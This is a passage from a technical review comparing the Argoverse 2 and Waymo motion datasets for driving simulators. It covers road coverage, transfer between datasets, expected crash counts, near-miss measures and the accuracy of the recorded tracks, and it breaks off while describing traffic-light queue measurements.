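
| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 6, all in the United States | 6, all in the United States |
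| Distinct road | 2,220 km | 1,750 km |
| Scenarios or segments per km of road | 113 scenarios | 59 segments |
| Distinct tracks | 13.9 million | 7.6 million |
| Average tracks per recording | 73 in 11 s | 74 in 20 s |
| Average length of a track | 5.2 s | 7.0 s |
| Objects in view at one time | About 34 | About 26 |

Argoverse 2 appears to cover 27 per cent more road, but the two figures may not measure the same thing, and the difference is small enough to be an effect of the counting. Waymo divided the ground into 25-metre cells and counted the cells that its vehicles had entered. A car passes through 40 cells when it drives one kilometre due north, but about 57 when it drives the same distance diagonally across the grid, so the method can overstate the length of a road by up to 41 per cent. Wilson and colleagues do not say how they measured their 2,220 km.

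The scenarios were recorded close together, with an average of one for every nine metres of road in Argoverse 2. Neither dataset reserves a city for testing. Waymo put everything that one vehicle recorded on one day into the same set, so moments from a single drive don't appear in both the training and test sets, but the same streets can appear in both if they were recorded on different days. A good score on the test set therefore shows how a simulator performs in cities that also supplied its training data.

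Argoverse 2's higher number of objects in view may not mean its streets are busier, since it includes more object types and Waymo's tracks have a limited range.

Most road users in both datasets are vehicles. In Waymo's data, 57 per cent of scenes have at least one pedestrian, 20 per cent have four or more, and 16 per cent have a cyclist. Of the marked pairs in the interactive validation set, 77.5 per cent are two vehicles, 14.9 per cent a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6 per cent a vehicle and a cyclist. Wilson and colleagues report a forecasting test on 9,955 samples from an early version of Argoverse 2: 8,713 vehicles, 677 pedestrians, 439 buses, 87 cyclists and 39 motorcyclists. Motorcyclists made up only 0.4 per cent of the sample, even though the search for scenarios favoured unusual road users. A test of how a simulator handles motorcyclists would therefore rest on few cases, and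 many of those may come from Miami, where motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent as in Detroit.

### Manoeuvres

In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) converted Argoverse 2, Waymo and a third dataset, nuScenes, to a common format and compared the vehicles whose motion models must predict in each. Between 54 and 68 per cent of these vehicles went straight, depending on the dataset, so ordinary driving is still the largest part of all three. The share turning left or right was about twice as high in Waymo as in Argoverse 2.

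They also measured how far each vehicle ended up from the position predicted by simply extrapolating its past movement. In Argoverse 2, about 46 per cent of vehicles fell in the easiest class, with an error below 10 metres after six seconds, compared with about 24 per cent in Waymo's data. Waymo chose vehicles that did not travel straight at constant speed, while Argo AI chose focal agents for being interesting, which it judged by four factors besides movement. The extrapolation error also depends on speed, since a slow car can't end up far from its predicted position. The comparison is good evidence that Waymo's prediction targets turn and change speed more, but weaker evidence about the rest of the traffic, which a simulator also has to model accurately.

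In *Beyond Features*, Demmler, Häringer and colleagues at Bosch (2025) compared Argoverse 2 with the company's own recordings from Stuttgart in Germany and Sunnyvale in California, which they had not mined for interesting behaviour. Argoverse 2 had many more stationary road users, such as parked cars and cars waiting at red lights. Its fastest vehicles averaged about 70 kilometres per hour over 11 seconds, compared with about 150 in the Bosch data, which include country roads and German motorways.

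### What both datasets lack

The top speed in Argoverse 2 is 70 kilometres per hour, so the dataset has essentially no fast highway driving, and Demmler and colleagues describe it as purely urban. Waymo searched for merges, and some of those may be on highways, but 1,750 kilometres of road in and around six cities cannot include much of the country's highway and rural network. A good score on either dataset is therefore little evidence of how well a simulator handles overtaking on a two-lane country road or joining a motorway at speed.

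Both datasets contain only recordings from the United States, so they include no driving on the left and few if any examples of European or Asian driving customs. Researchers studying those need other data. *COTTA* (2026), for example, adapts forecasting models from Argoverse 2 to 20,739 scenarios that two vehicles recorded on fixed routes in Daejeon and Sejong, South Korea.

Neither Waymo's nor Argoverse 2's motion scenarios have weather labels, so users cannot check whether simulated drivers leave longer gaps on wet roads. Wilson and colleagues state that the Argoverse 2 datasets range from snowy to sunny, and they chose the recordings in their camera and lidar collection by hand, partly for noteworthy weather. They scored the motion data on five criteria, but none concerned weather, so those scenarios include rain or snow only where the selected logs happened to contain it. Argo AI recorded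 the data in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had changed how much people travelled and at what times.

### Transfer from one dataset to another

Transfer experiments are a more direct way to test whether differences between datasets affect a model's performance than counting cities and turns. Researchers train a forecasting model on one dataset, test it on another, and compare its errors with those of a model trained on the second dataset.

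Differences in format between datasets can easily distort a test of how well a model trained on one forecasts on another. Wilson and colleagues took a model trained to forecast three seconds ahead on the first Argoverse dataset and tested it on Argoverse 2. Its final error at six seconds was 6.82 metres, against 2.91 metres for a model trained on Argoverse 2. At three seconds its error was 1.88 metres. The large gap at six seconds reflects both unfamiliar traffic and a longer forecast than the model was trained to make.

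Feng and colleagues removed this problem by giving every model two seconds of past motion and having it predict the next six seconds. They also left out features that some datasets lack and spaced the map points evenly. The table shows their results for a small model called AutoBot. The error is the distance in metres between a vehicle's true final position and the closest of six forecasts, plus a penalty if the model gave that forecast a low probability. In each cell, the first number is for training on all the available data, and the second is for training on 30,000 samples from each dataset.

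| Trained on | Error on nuScenes | Error on Argoverse 2 | Error on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.36 / 3.38 | 4.48 / 4.48 | 6.89 / 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2 | 4.35 / 4.67 | 2.51 / 2.90 | 4.43 / 5.07 |
| Waymo | 3.73 / 4.42 | 3.23 / 4.04 | 2.47 / 3.22 |
| All three | 3.07 / 3.25 | 2.54 / 2.80 | 2.47 / 3.13 |

Every model trained on a single dataset did worse when tested on another. When each model was trained on its full dataset, the Argoverse 2 model's error on Waymo was 79 per cent higher than that of the model trained on Waymo. The Waymo model did better in the reverse test, with an error on Argoverse 2 only 29 per cent higher than the Argoverse 2 model's. Two larger models showed the same pattern. Feng and colleagues conclude that models trained on Waymo generalise best because its data are larger in volume and more diverse.

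The runs with equal samples help separate the effect of dataset size from that of diversity. With 30,000 samples each, the two penalties are 57 and 39 per cent, so the asymmetry shrinks but remains. On nuScenes, which neither model was trained on, Waymo's advantage over Argoverse 2 falls from 0.62 to 0.25, so more than half of it came from having ten times as many training examples. The rest is consistent with Waymo's prediction targets covering a wider range of movement.

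Models transfer between the two datasets better when forecasting pedestrians than when forecasting vehicles. AutoBot's error on Waymo pedestrians was 25 per cent higher after training on Argoverse 2 than after training on Waymo, and its error on Argoverse 2 pedestrians was 14 per cent higher after training on Waymo than after training on Argoverse 2. This doesn't necessarily mean that pedestrians behave more alike across the datasets than vehicles do, because pedestrians move slowly and depend less on the layout of lanes.

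Part of the penalty for vehicles could still come from the way each company processed its recordings. To check, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on single cities within nuPlan, a dataset that one company recorded and processed in one way. The model trained on Boston had an error of 2.2 in Boston and 4.1 in Pittsburgh, where the model trained on Pittsburgh had an error of 2.4. Moving between two American cities can therefore raise a model's error considerably, even when the data format stays the same. The Boston model did better in Singapore, where people drive on the left, than in Pittsburgh, so geography is evidently a poor guide to which places will resemble each other.

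In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) looked for a better guide to transfer across 24 datasets. They trained a neural network to turn each scene into 32 numbers that capture how its road users move and interact, and described each dataset by the average and spread of those numbers. They then used a KL divergence again to measure how well each dataset's description approximates every other's. Across 552 pairs of datasets, this divergence had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the transfer error (1 would mean identical order). Choosing the training dataset by this divergence gave one of the three best sources for 83 per cent of the targets, compared with 21 per cent when choosing the largest dataset.

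Their results agree with those of Feng and colleagues on the main point, that Waymo and Argoverse 2 are both good datasets to train on and that Waymo is one of the hardest to predict after training on other datasets. When the comparison used a network that had not been trained on Waymo's data, the divergence was 97 when Waymo was used to approximate Argoverse 2 and 157 the other way round. Both datasets were much further from motorway traffic. For highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways, the divergence was 214 from another German motorway dataset, 1,970 from Waymo and 5,330 from Argoverse 2. The forecasts covered only three seconds, so the differences might be larger over the eight seconds of a Waymo simulation.

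Good transfer shows that a dataset contains useful examples of many kinds of movement, but not that those movements occur at realistic rates. If Waymo had kept U-turns a hundred times as often as other driving, a model trained on its data would probably forecast U-turns in other cities well, but a simulator built from the same data would produce far too many. Poor transfer is also ambiguous, because unfamiliar roads, different maps and noisier tracks can raise the error even if people drive the same way.

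Training a model further on a new dataset can reduce its error there but increase its error on the original dataset. When Feng and colleagues took an AutoBot model trained on Waymo and continued its training on Argoverse 2, its error fell by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but rose by 0.52 on Waymo. When they started with Argoverse 2 and continued on Waymo, the error fell by 2.06 on Waymo and rose by 0.98 on Argoverse 2. A team that tunes its sim agents to one city's recordings should therefore test them again on the recordings it used before.

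Synthetic training data transferred worst. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 scenes in which simple rules had generated both the roads and the traffic. Its error on nuScenes was 14.35, compared with 3.55 after training on nuScenes itself. When Li and colleagues plotted scenes from Waymo, nuPlan and the same kind of rule-based generator by overall structure, the two recorded datasets largely overlapped and the synthetic scenes were separate from them.

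Results on one dataset can also hide differences between models. *STEP* (2025) compares several forecasting models on Argoverse 2 and on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. All did substantially worse on the roundabouts when trained only on Argoverse 2, but further training on a small part of rounD brought them level with models trained on it from scratch. FJMP and Wayformer performed about equally well on Argoverse 2, but FJMP did much worse than Wayformer on the roundabouts.

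## Estimating how many rare events the data contain

Argo AI and Waymo filled their datasets with difficult driving, which isn't necessarily dangerous. "Rare events" may mean uncommon road users such as motorcyclists, uncommon manoeuvres such as U-turns, or crashes and near-crashes. A dataset can contain thousands of cyclists and U-turns without a single crash, which makes it hard to check whether a simulator's drivers crash as often as real ones.

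### What each search enriched

| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon road users | Higher scores for the rarer types | Searches for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists |
| Uncommon manoeuvres | Higher scores for sharp turns, hard braking and lane changes | Searches for merges, lane changes and turns |
| Crashes and near-crashes | No specific search | Searches for pairs that came very close or accelerated hard |

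Argo AI's search still left few of the rarer road users to test on. In the early forecasting test by Wilson and colleagues, only 39 of the 9,955 samples were motorcyclists and 87 were cyclists. A simple method that copies the most similar recorded paths missed 61 per cent of the motorcyclists and 70 per cent of the ordinary vehicles. The margin of error on the motorcyclists' miss rate is about 15 percentage points, so the sample is too small to establish whether they are easier to forecast than ordinary vehicles. If the released test set has the same proportions, it includes about 98 motorcyclists and 218 cyclists, and the margin for motorcyclists is still about 10 points.

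The Waymo dataset has no separate type for motorcyclists, but it has many more cyclists than Argoverse 2. Ettinger and colleagues report that 10.4 per cent of scenarios in the standard validation set require a forecast for at least one cyclist. That is about 4,600 scenarios, from at least 1,500 different segments.

Researchers can count road users and manoeuvres directly from the tracks. Counting crashes this way is unreliable because most apparent collisions come from errors in the recorded positions and box sizes. A better way to estimate the expected number of crashes is to multiply the crash rate in ordinary driving by the amount of driving in the dataset.

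### Expected crashes in the AVs' own driving

For $h$ hours of driving at an average speed of $v$ miles per hour, with $c$ crashes per mile, the expected number of crashes is

$$\lambda = h\,v\,c$$

If the AVs averaged 20 miles per hour, including stops, Waymo's 574 hours would cover 11,480 miles and Argoverse 2's 763 hours would cover 15,260 miles. That speed is probably too high, since Wilson and colleagues found that the moving vehicles in Argoverse 2's Sensor Dataset averaged about 16 miles per hour.

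A suitable crash rate comes from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas. The human drivers had 4.06 police-recorded crash involvements per million miles, excluding interstates and freeways, according to TechSpot. This rate is based on about 222 billion miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so chance has little effect on it.

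At that rate, the expected number of police-reported crashes in the Waymo AVs' driving is $11{,}480 \times 4.06 / 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 0.047. The table repeats the calculation for Argoverse 2 and for three kinds of more serious crash, using the crash rates for human drivers that Waymo publishes alongside its own safety record.

| Kind of crash | Human rate per million miles | Expected in Waymo's 574 hours | Expected in Argoverse 2's 763 hours |
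|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported | 4.06 | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.018 | 0.025 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

Waymo's injury rate is close to the IIHS rate for all police-reported crashes because Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The IIHS rate has neither adjustment.

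If crashes occur independently, the chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of crashes. This is 4.6 per cent for Waymo's 574 hours and 6 per cent for Argoverse 2's 763 hours. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumptions, because doubling the assumed speed only doubles $\lambda$, and so does allowing for the roughly half of all crashes that IIHS says go unreported.

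Mining could make a larger difference. The estimate assumes ordinary driving, but Waymo selected the dataset's scenes by searching a far larger collection of logs. If that collection was 100 times the size of the dataset, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about five police-reported crashes. Waymo's search for pairs of road users that came very close could have picked up some such crashes. But crashes are not among the nine kinds of interaction that Waymo looked for, and a company might well prefer not to publish its own.

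### Adding the other road users

Each recording includes vehicles other than the AV, and these can crash too. Waymo's 7.64 million tracks average 7.04 seconds, for a total of 14,940 hours. Argoverse 2's 13.9 million tracks average 5.16 seconds, for a total of 19,920 hours. If all these road users drove at 20 miles per hour, they would cover about 299,000 miles in Waymo and 398,000 in Argoverse 2, with 1.2 and 1.6 expected police-reported crash involvements.

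These figures are much too high, because many of the tracks belong to parked cars, pedestrians or, in Argoverse 2, objects such as traffic cones. Wilson and colleagues found that about 28 per cent of vehicles in the Sensor Dataset were moving. Applying that share and the average speed of about 16 miles per hour to both motion datasets reduces the distances to about 68,000 miles for Waymo and 91,000 for Argoverse 2, and the expected numbers to 0.28 and 0.37.

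Even these numbers are rough. They count pedestrians as vehicles, and the share of moving vehicles comes from scenes that Argo AI picked by hand for a different dataset. The crash rate counts every vehicle involved, so a collision between two tracked cars counts twice. But unless mining added crashes, the two datasets together probably contain less than one crash serious enough for a police report.

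### What an absence of crashes shows

Suppose that a user checks every apparent collision and finds that none is real. This doesn't mean that the crash rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can be. If each unit of driving has a small chance $r$ of containing a crash, the chance of finding none in $n$ units is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

This chance falls to 5 per cent when $rn$ is about 3, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

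By June 2026, for example, Waymo's driverless cars had had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, but they had driven very different distances in the three cities. The table gives rates per million miles.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.142 | 0.17 |
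| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.348 | 0.22 |

The count of zero in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers, but in Atlanta the same count is compatible with a rate higher than the human one. Austin is borderline, because a two-sided 95 per cent interval replaces the 3 with 3.7 and raises its bound to 0.175, just above the human rate.

The motion datasets are far smaller. If the Waymo AVs had no crash in 11,480 miles, the upper bound on their crash rate would be about 261 per million miles, or 64 times the human rate. Including the other moving road users lowers the bound to about 44 per million miles, or 11 times the human rate. If drivers crashed five times as often as real ones, a dataset the size of Waymo's would still have about a one-in-four chance of containing no crashes.

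The rule also requires independent units, and Waymo's overlapping scenarios aren't independent. Setting $n$ to the 44,920 test scenarios would give a bound of 0.007 per cent per scenario. Using the roughly 15,500 segments they come from gives a more defensible bound of 0.019 per cent per segment. Both bounds describe driving that Waymo selected, and ordinary driving may have a different crash rate.

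### Validating a simulated crash rate

Suppose the AV crashes in one of every 10,000 eight-second simulator rollouts. At 20 miles per hour, that is about 2,250 crashes per million miles, more than 500 times the human rate. If real drivers crashed that often, 15,500 independent recordings of the same length would still have about a 21 per cent chance of containing no crash, so the recordings alone can't rule out even a crash rate this high.

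A developer can measure the simulator's crash rate very precisely by running millions of rollouts, but this adds nothing to what the recordings show about the real rate. To measure a real rate to within 20 per cent, a researcher needs about 96 crashes. At the human rate, that would take about 24 million miles of driving, some 2,000 times as much as the Waymo AVs recorded for the dataset.

A developer could instead compare the simulator with police statistics, but a simulator usually counts every contact between two boxes, including scrapes that nobody would report. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that only 22 per cent were serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police. If the same share applied to human drivers, 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles would correspond to about 18 contacts of any kind.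 A simulator with that contact rate might therefore be quite realistic, although the share could well differ for human drivers.

The recordings are just as weak a test for a simulator with too few crashes. Several teams in the first Sim Agents Challenge added steps to remove collisions, and a simulator with no crashes has the same crash rate as crash-free recordings. Montali and colleagues see this as a limitation of the Waymo data, which have "few examples from the tail distribution of real driving." They suggest mining more close calls and collisions from real driving, or generating difficult starting scenes. Mining would give sim agents more realistic examples to learn from, but it wouldn't show how often crashes should happen unless the developer also knew how much driving was searched.

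### How rare unusual driving is in Waymo's logs

A separate dataset that Waymo released in 2025 gives a rough measure of how rare unusual situations are. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe using hand-written rules and AI models that can interpret images to search for situations such as road closures, cyclists losing control, animals on the road and emergency vehicles blocking the way. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, the search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent. Human reviewers accepted about 30 per cent of those miles, or roughly 0.03 per cent of the original driving.

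The true share may be higher, because the reviewers could remove false finds but couldn't add events that the search had missed. The share also depends on what Waymo chose to look for. Even by this count, unusual driving is much more common than crashes. The search and review left about 2,100 miles of it, whereas human drivers would have had about 26 police-reported crashes over the full 6.39 million miles.

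If the motion datasets were random samples of driving, 0.03 per cent would be about 10 minutes of Waymo's 574 hours and 14 minutes of Argoverse 2's 763 hours. Mining may have raised these amounts, though Xu and colleagues still describe Waymo's motion data as mostly ordinary driving.

The 2025 dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Xu and colleagues put the total at about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of 20 seconds add up to about 22 hours. The dataset is meant for end-to-end driving software, which plans a path directly from camera images. Each segment has images from eight cameras around the AV, a simple route instruction (left, right or straight on) and the AV's own position and speed. For the validation segments, human experts scored three possible paths for the AV on a scale from 0 to 10. Developers can use these scores to test whether driving software makes a sensible choice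 in an unusual situation, even if that choice differs from what the recorded AV did.

The dataset can't replace the motion recordings as a test of simulated traffic, because its listed contents don't include the tracks of other road users. A simulator that represents road users as moving boxes would have no starting positions for them and no recorded behaviour to compare its drivers with. Someone could extract tracks from the images, but those tracks would contain errors. Some of the hazards also wouldn't fit the motion format. For example, one segment shows a flock of birds, which isn't a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.

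*WaymoQA* (2025), a set of questions about safety-critical scenes in this dataset, reports that critical events often last only about two to four seconds. Most of the driving in a segment chosen for an unusual event can therefore be ordinary.

### Grading scenarios by how close they came to a crash

Near-crashes are more common than crashes and could substitute for them, but it is difficult to decide what counts as a near-crash. The usual measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed. For one car following another, it is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 12 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

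Researchers disagree on how short this time has to be. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of generated driving scenarios, calls anything below 1 second a near miss and anything below 0.5 seconds unsafe. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) sets the limit for a near miss at 3 seconds, so it would include the car in the example, while *AgentDrive* would not. *A knowledge-augmented dataset of high-risk driving scenarios with LLM annotations* (2026) uses a limit of 5 seconds to select high-risk events. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that there is no standard way to label how critical a situation is. Two of the measures tested in that paper marked nearly every case as critical, so they were useless for telling cases apart.

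A high limit on time to collision also counts ordinary driving as rare events. A driver approaching a stationary queue at 12 metres per second has a time to collision of 2.5 seconds at 30 metres. Braking at about 2.7 metres per second squared would still stop the car 3 metres short of the queue, and few people would call that a near miss.

When road users' paths cross, researchers often measure the time between their arrivals at the crossing point. *InterScenes* (2026) uses this gap to compare a new driving dataset of the same name with two older ones. The gap was under 1 second in 2.59 per cent of cases in nuScenes, 11.00 per cent in INTERACTION and 11.60 per cent in InterScenes. With a limit of 3 seconds, the shares were 5.88, 14.20 and 24.20 per cent. INTERACTION's makers chose locations and times of day with busy traffic, so the differences partly reflect where and when the data were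 recorded. The shares for INTERACTION and InterScenes are close at 1 second but far apart at 3, so a share of near misses is hard to interpret without its time limit.

*SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) graded about 170,000 Waymo motion scenarios. It scored each road user on measures such as speed and acceleration, and each pair of road users on measures such as time to collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash. It then gave each scenario a weighted score that combined the most extreme value of each measure.

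They also asked what would have happened if someone had not been paying attention. They replaced each road user's recorded path in turn with one that continued along the lane at constant speed, while everyone else moved as recorded. They used the new score if it was higher. This helps identify situations that look safe in the recording but could have been dangerous, such as when a driver brakes early for a pedestrian.

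Stoler and colleagues set aside the highest-scoring 20 per cent of scenarios, about 35,000, as a test set. They chose that percentage themselves and used no fixed limits, so it doesn't measure how many of Waymo's scenarios are near misses. The recorded tracks averaged 0.017 collisions each in the high-scoring group and 0.005 in the rest. At the human rate, a car driving for eight seconds at 20 miles per hour has about a one-in-5.5-million chance of a police-reported crash, so even 0.005 is nearly 28,000 times too high for a real crash rate. Errors in the data and in the collision test must account for almost all of these collisions. The higher figure suggests that road users came closer together in the high-scoring scenarios, but some of the difference is automatic because collisions count towards the score.

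The grading is more useful for finding weaknesses that don't show up in an average. Stoler and colleagues trained the forecasting model MTR only on lower-scoring scenarios. Its average error at the end of the forecast was 1.59 metres in both the lower-scoring and high-scoring groups. But its predicted paths hit other road users' recorded paths more than twice as often in the high-scoring group, with 0.100 collisions per path compared with 0.044. A simulator builder could use the same scores to report results for the most demanding scenarios separately.

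Anyone with the Waymo data can also choose a time-to-collision limit, publish it and count the scenarios that fall below it. This is harder with Argoverse 2 because it doesn't give object sizes. If an assumed car length makes a gap 1 metre too long, and the gap is closing at 2 metres per second, the calculated time to collision is half a second too long. *AgentDrive*'s limit for an unsafe encounter is also half a second.

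Private logs are larger, but they may not contain crashes either. *Conditional Flow-VAE* draws on a company's own recordings, from which researchers selected about 500 real safety-critical clips, none with a collision. *CrashDiffuser* (2026) notes that public near-crash data with complete tracks are limited, and instead generates collisions starting from Waymo scenarios.

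## Checking how accurately the motion was recorded

Software estimated the positions in both datasets from sensor data recorded by moving cars. An error of a few centimetres hardly matters in forecasting, where predictions often miss by metres. It matters more in judging a simulator, because the tests compare speeds, accelerations and gaps between road users, and small position errors can distort all three.

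### From lidar returns to tracks

Waymo labelled its recordings with a system that Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*. "Offboard" means that the system runs after the drive, so it can use large models and look at what the sensors saw later. It has three steps:

1. Detection: a neural network finds objects in the lidar data and draws a box around each one.
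2. Linking: a tracker joins the boxes that belong to the same object. It predicts where each object should be next and looks for a box nearby.
3. Refinement: further networks redraw the boxes using the lidar points from the object's whole track.

The refinement step treats parked and moving objects differently. For a parked car, it merges the points from every moment and draws a single box, so the car doesn't appear to jitter. For a moving car, it redraws the box at each moment using the points and boxes from before and after. If a van is half hidden now but in full view a second later, the later view helps to show how long it is.

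Future frames make the boxes more accurate. With points from the current frame only, 58.0 per cent of the boxes around moving vehicles met a strict accuracy standard. Adding two frames on each side raised this to 63.6 per cent, and using the whole track raised it to 65.8 per cent.

Argoverse 2's tracks come from a simpler process. Wilson and colleagues state that the tracks "contain errors typical of a real-time 3D tracking method" and that a forecasting model should cope with this noise. Argo AI removed very short-lived tracks, smoothed the positions over time and resampled them at exactly ten per second. It released neither the unsmoothed tracks nor the smoothing software, so users can't measure what the smoothing changed.

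*Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) gives examples of tracking errors from the first Argoverse dataset. In one, a car's recorded position oscillates, and in another, the track jumps from one vehicle to its neighbour. A model that predicts a smooth, sensible path scores badly on such a track because the recording is wrong.

### Waymo's check against human labels

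To compare their automatic labelling system with people, Qi and colleagues had three experienced labellers relabel five 20-second sequences from Waymo's perception dataset. The researchers then scored both the new human labels and the automatic ones against the original human labels.

The score is average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when a labeller finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the original box enough, where overlap is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. The table gives the results for vehicles, first for three-dimensional boxes and then for boxes seen from above, which ignores height.

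| Boxes compared | Overlap required | People | Waymo's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.7 | 86.45 | 85.37 |
| Complete | 0.8 | 60.49 | 56.93 |
| From above | 0.7 | 93.86 | 92.80 |
| From above | 0.8 | 86.27 | 87.55 |

The system is about as accurate as the average labeller. It falls furthest short on complete boxes at the stricter standard, mostly because of errors in height. These errors matter little in a simulator that moves boxes across a map.

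The human baseline may be fairly low. According to *DetZero* (2023), which presents a later labelling system, the people who relabelled the sequences worked from single frames, whereas the original labels drew on many. But Qi and colleagues say the relabellers followed the same protocol as the original labellers. On the same five sequences, *DetZero*'s system scored 3.79 points above the relabellers and 4.87 above Waymo's system at an overlap of 0.7.

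The overlap test is also a loose check on movement. If a box has the right size and direction but is a distance $d$ too far forward on a car of length $L$, the overlap is $(L-d)/(L+d)$. For a car 4.8 metres long, the box can be off by 0.85 metres and still pass a threshold of 0.7, or by 0.53 metres and pass a threshold of 0.8.

Ettinger and colleagues therefore measured the errors in metres on the same five sequences. The automatic boxes had about the same spread of errors as the human ones, while a detector of the kind that runs on the car during a drive had a much larger average error. This is good evidence that working offline helped, but the five sequences total only 100 seconds, and the study checked the positions of objects but not their motion. A box that is always 10 centimetres too far forward still gives the right speed, but if that error appears between one sample and the next,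 it adds 1 metre per second to the apparent speed.

### What smoothing removes

Speed and acceleration are very sensitive to position errors. Suppose each position has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the samples are $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds apart. A user who calculates speed from two successive positions, and acceleration from three, gets errors with standard deviations of

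$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t}, \qquad \sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{\Delta t^2}$$

A position error of only 2 centimetres produces a speed error of 0.28 metres per second and an acceleration error of 4.9 metres per second squared, which is as large as the deceleration in fairly hard braking. If a forecasting model extrapolates that speed error for eight seconds, its predicted position is 2.3 metres off. Smoothing reduces such errors, so the model can learn how people drive instead of how to ignore noise.

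Smoothing can also remove real movements. In a hypothetical case, a driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared for half a second and loses 4 metres per second. If the software replaces each position with the average over the surrounding second, the acceleration is averaged over that second too. The track then shows braking of at most 4 metres per second squared, spread over 1.5 seconds. The car still loses the same amount of speed, but a search for hard braking would miss the braking.

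The same averaging makes drivers seem to react sooner. If a driver moves off one second after the light turns green, the smoothed track starts to creep forward after half a second, because the average already includes some of the later movement.

Waymo's refinement network learned to match human labels rather than take a simple average, so it may preserve sudden changes better than this example suggests. Nobody outside the company can measure how well it does so, because Waymo has not released the full sensor data for these recordings. If smoothing did remove hard braking, the Sim Agents Challenge would not reveal it, because the challenge compares agents trained on smoothed tracks with other smoothed tracks.

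### Comparing the noise in the two datasets

*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a thesis, applies the same accuracy check to both datasets. It fits a model of smooth motion to five-second stretches of track. It rejects a track if the fitted position is more than 2 metres from the recorded one, or if the fitted acceleration is physically implausible. For vehicles, the limits are braking at more than 10 metres per second squared or accelerating at more than 6. The thesis then estimates the noise in the remaining tracks from how far their positions scatter around a smooth curve.

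| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Implausible tracks: vehicles | 0.86% | 0.05% |
| Implausible tracks: cyclists | 3.91% | 0.62% |
| Implausible tracks: pedestrians | 0.76% | 0.07% |
| Implausible tracks: the AV itself | 1.18% | 0% |
| Noise in the AV's position | 1.2 cm | 0.8 cm |
| Noise in vehicles' positions, part independent of distance | 4.4 cm | 1.7 cm |
| Noise in vehicles' positions, further part at 20 m from the AV | 6.2 cm | 2.7 cm |

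The percentages for Waymo exclude gaps that Waymo marks as missing data, which occur in about a fifth of vehicle tracks. Apart from these gaps, Waymo's tracks are clearly smoother than Argoverse 2's and have fewer impossible jumps, probably because of the offline labelling. The difference is smaller for pedestrians and cyclists. The distance-independent noise for cyclists is 2.7 centimetres in both datasets, and for pedestrians it is 1.8 centimetres in Argoverse 2 and 1.5 in Waymo.

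The check can't show that Waymo's tracks are closer to the truth, because it counts any departure from smooth motion as noise. If a company's software had smoothed away real braking, its tracks would score better. The check also misses slow errors. A box that drifts 30 centimetres sideways over two seconds and back again could fit a smooth curve well.

Even so, users of Argoverse 2 should calculate accelerations from the recorded velocities rather than from successive positions. If the 4.4-centimetre errors were independent from one sample to the next, accelerations calculated from positions would have an error of about 11 metres per second squared. The true error is probably smaller, since smoothing makes neighbouring errors similar. However, the AV's recorded velocity is sometimes unstable at the beginning and end of a recording, so a comparison of how the AV drives should leave out the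 last few samples.

### A comparison with helicopter video

A better test of the tracks would compare them with a recording from a different source. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) come close to this. They filmed Waymo's driverless cars from a helicopter over Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler in late January 2023, and compared their driving with that in the Waymo dataset. They conclude that the dataset has too few short headways and abrupt decelerations, and that models built on it may underestimate the variability and risk of real driving.

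The helicopter flew at 500 feet with a high-resolution camera, in sunny weather between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. The team checked the tracks against road markings whose positions it knew from satellite images. The error in the distance travelled by a car averaged 0.28 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.08 metres. For the gap between two cars, the standard deviation of the error was about 1.5 metres. The helicopter tracks are therefore probably less precise than Waymo's, but their errors are known.

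#### Leaving a queue at a traffic light

The strongest evidence comes from queues at traffic lights, where the team didn't need the helicopter tracks. The team went through the video frame by frame and noted when each departing car crossed a reference line. The time between one car's crossing and the next is the discharge headway. For the Waymo dataset, the team calculated when each car's front bumper crossed the stop line.

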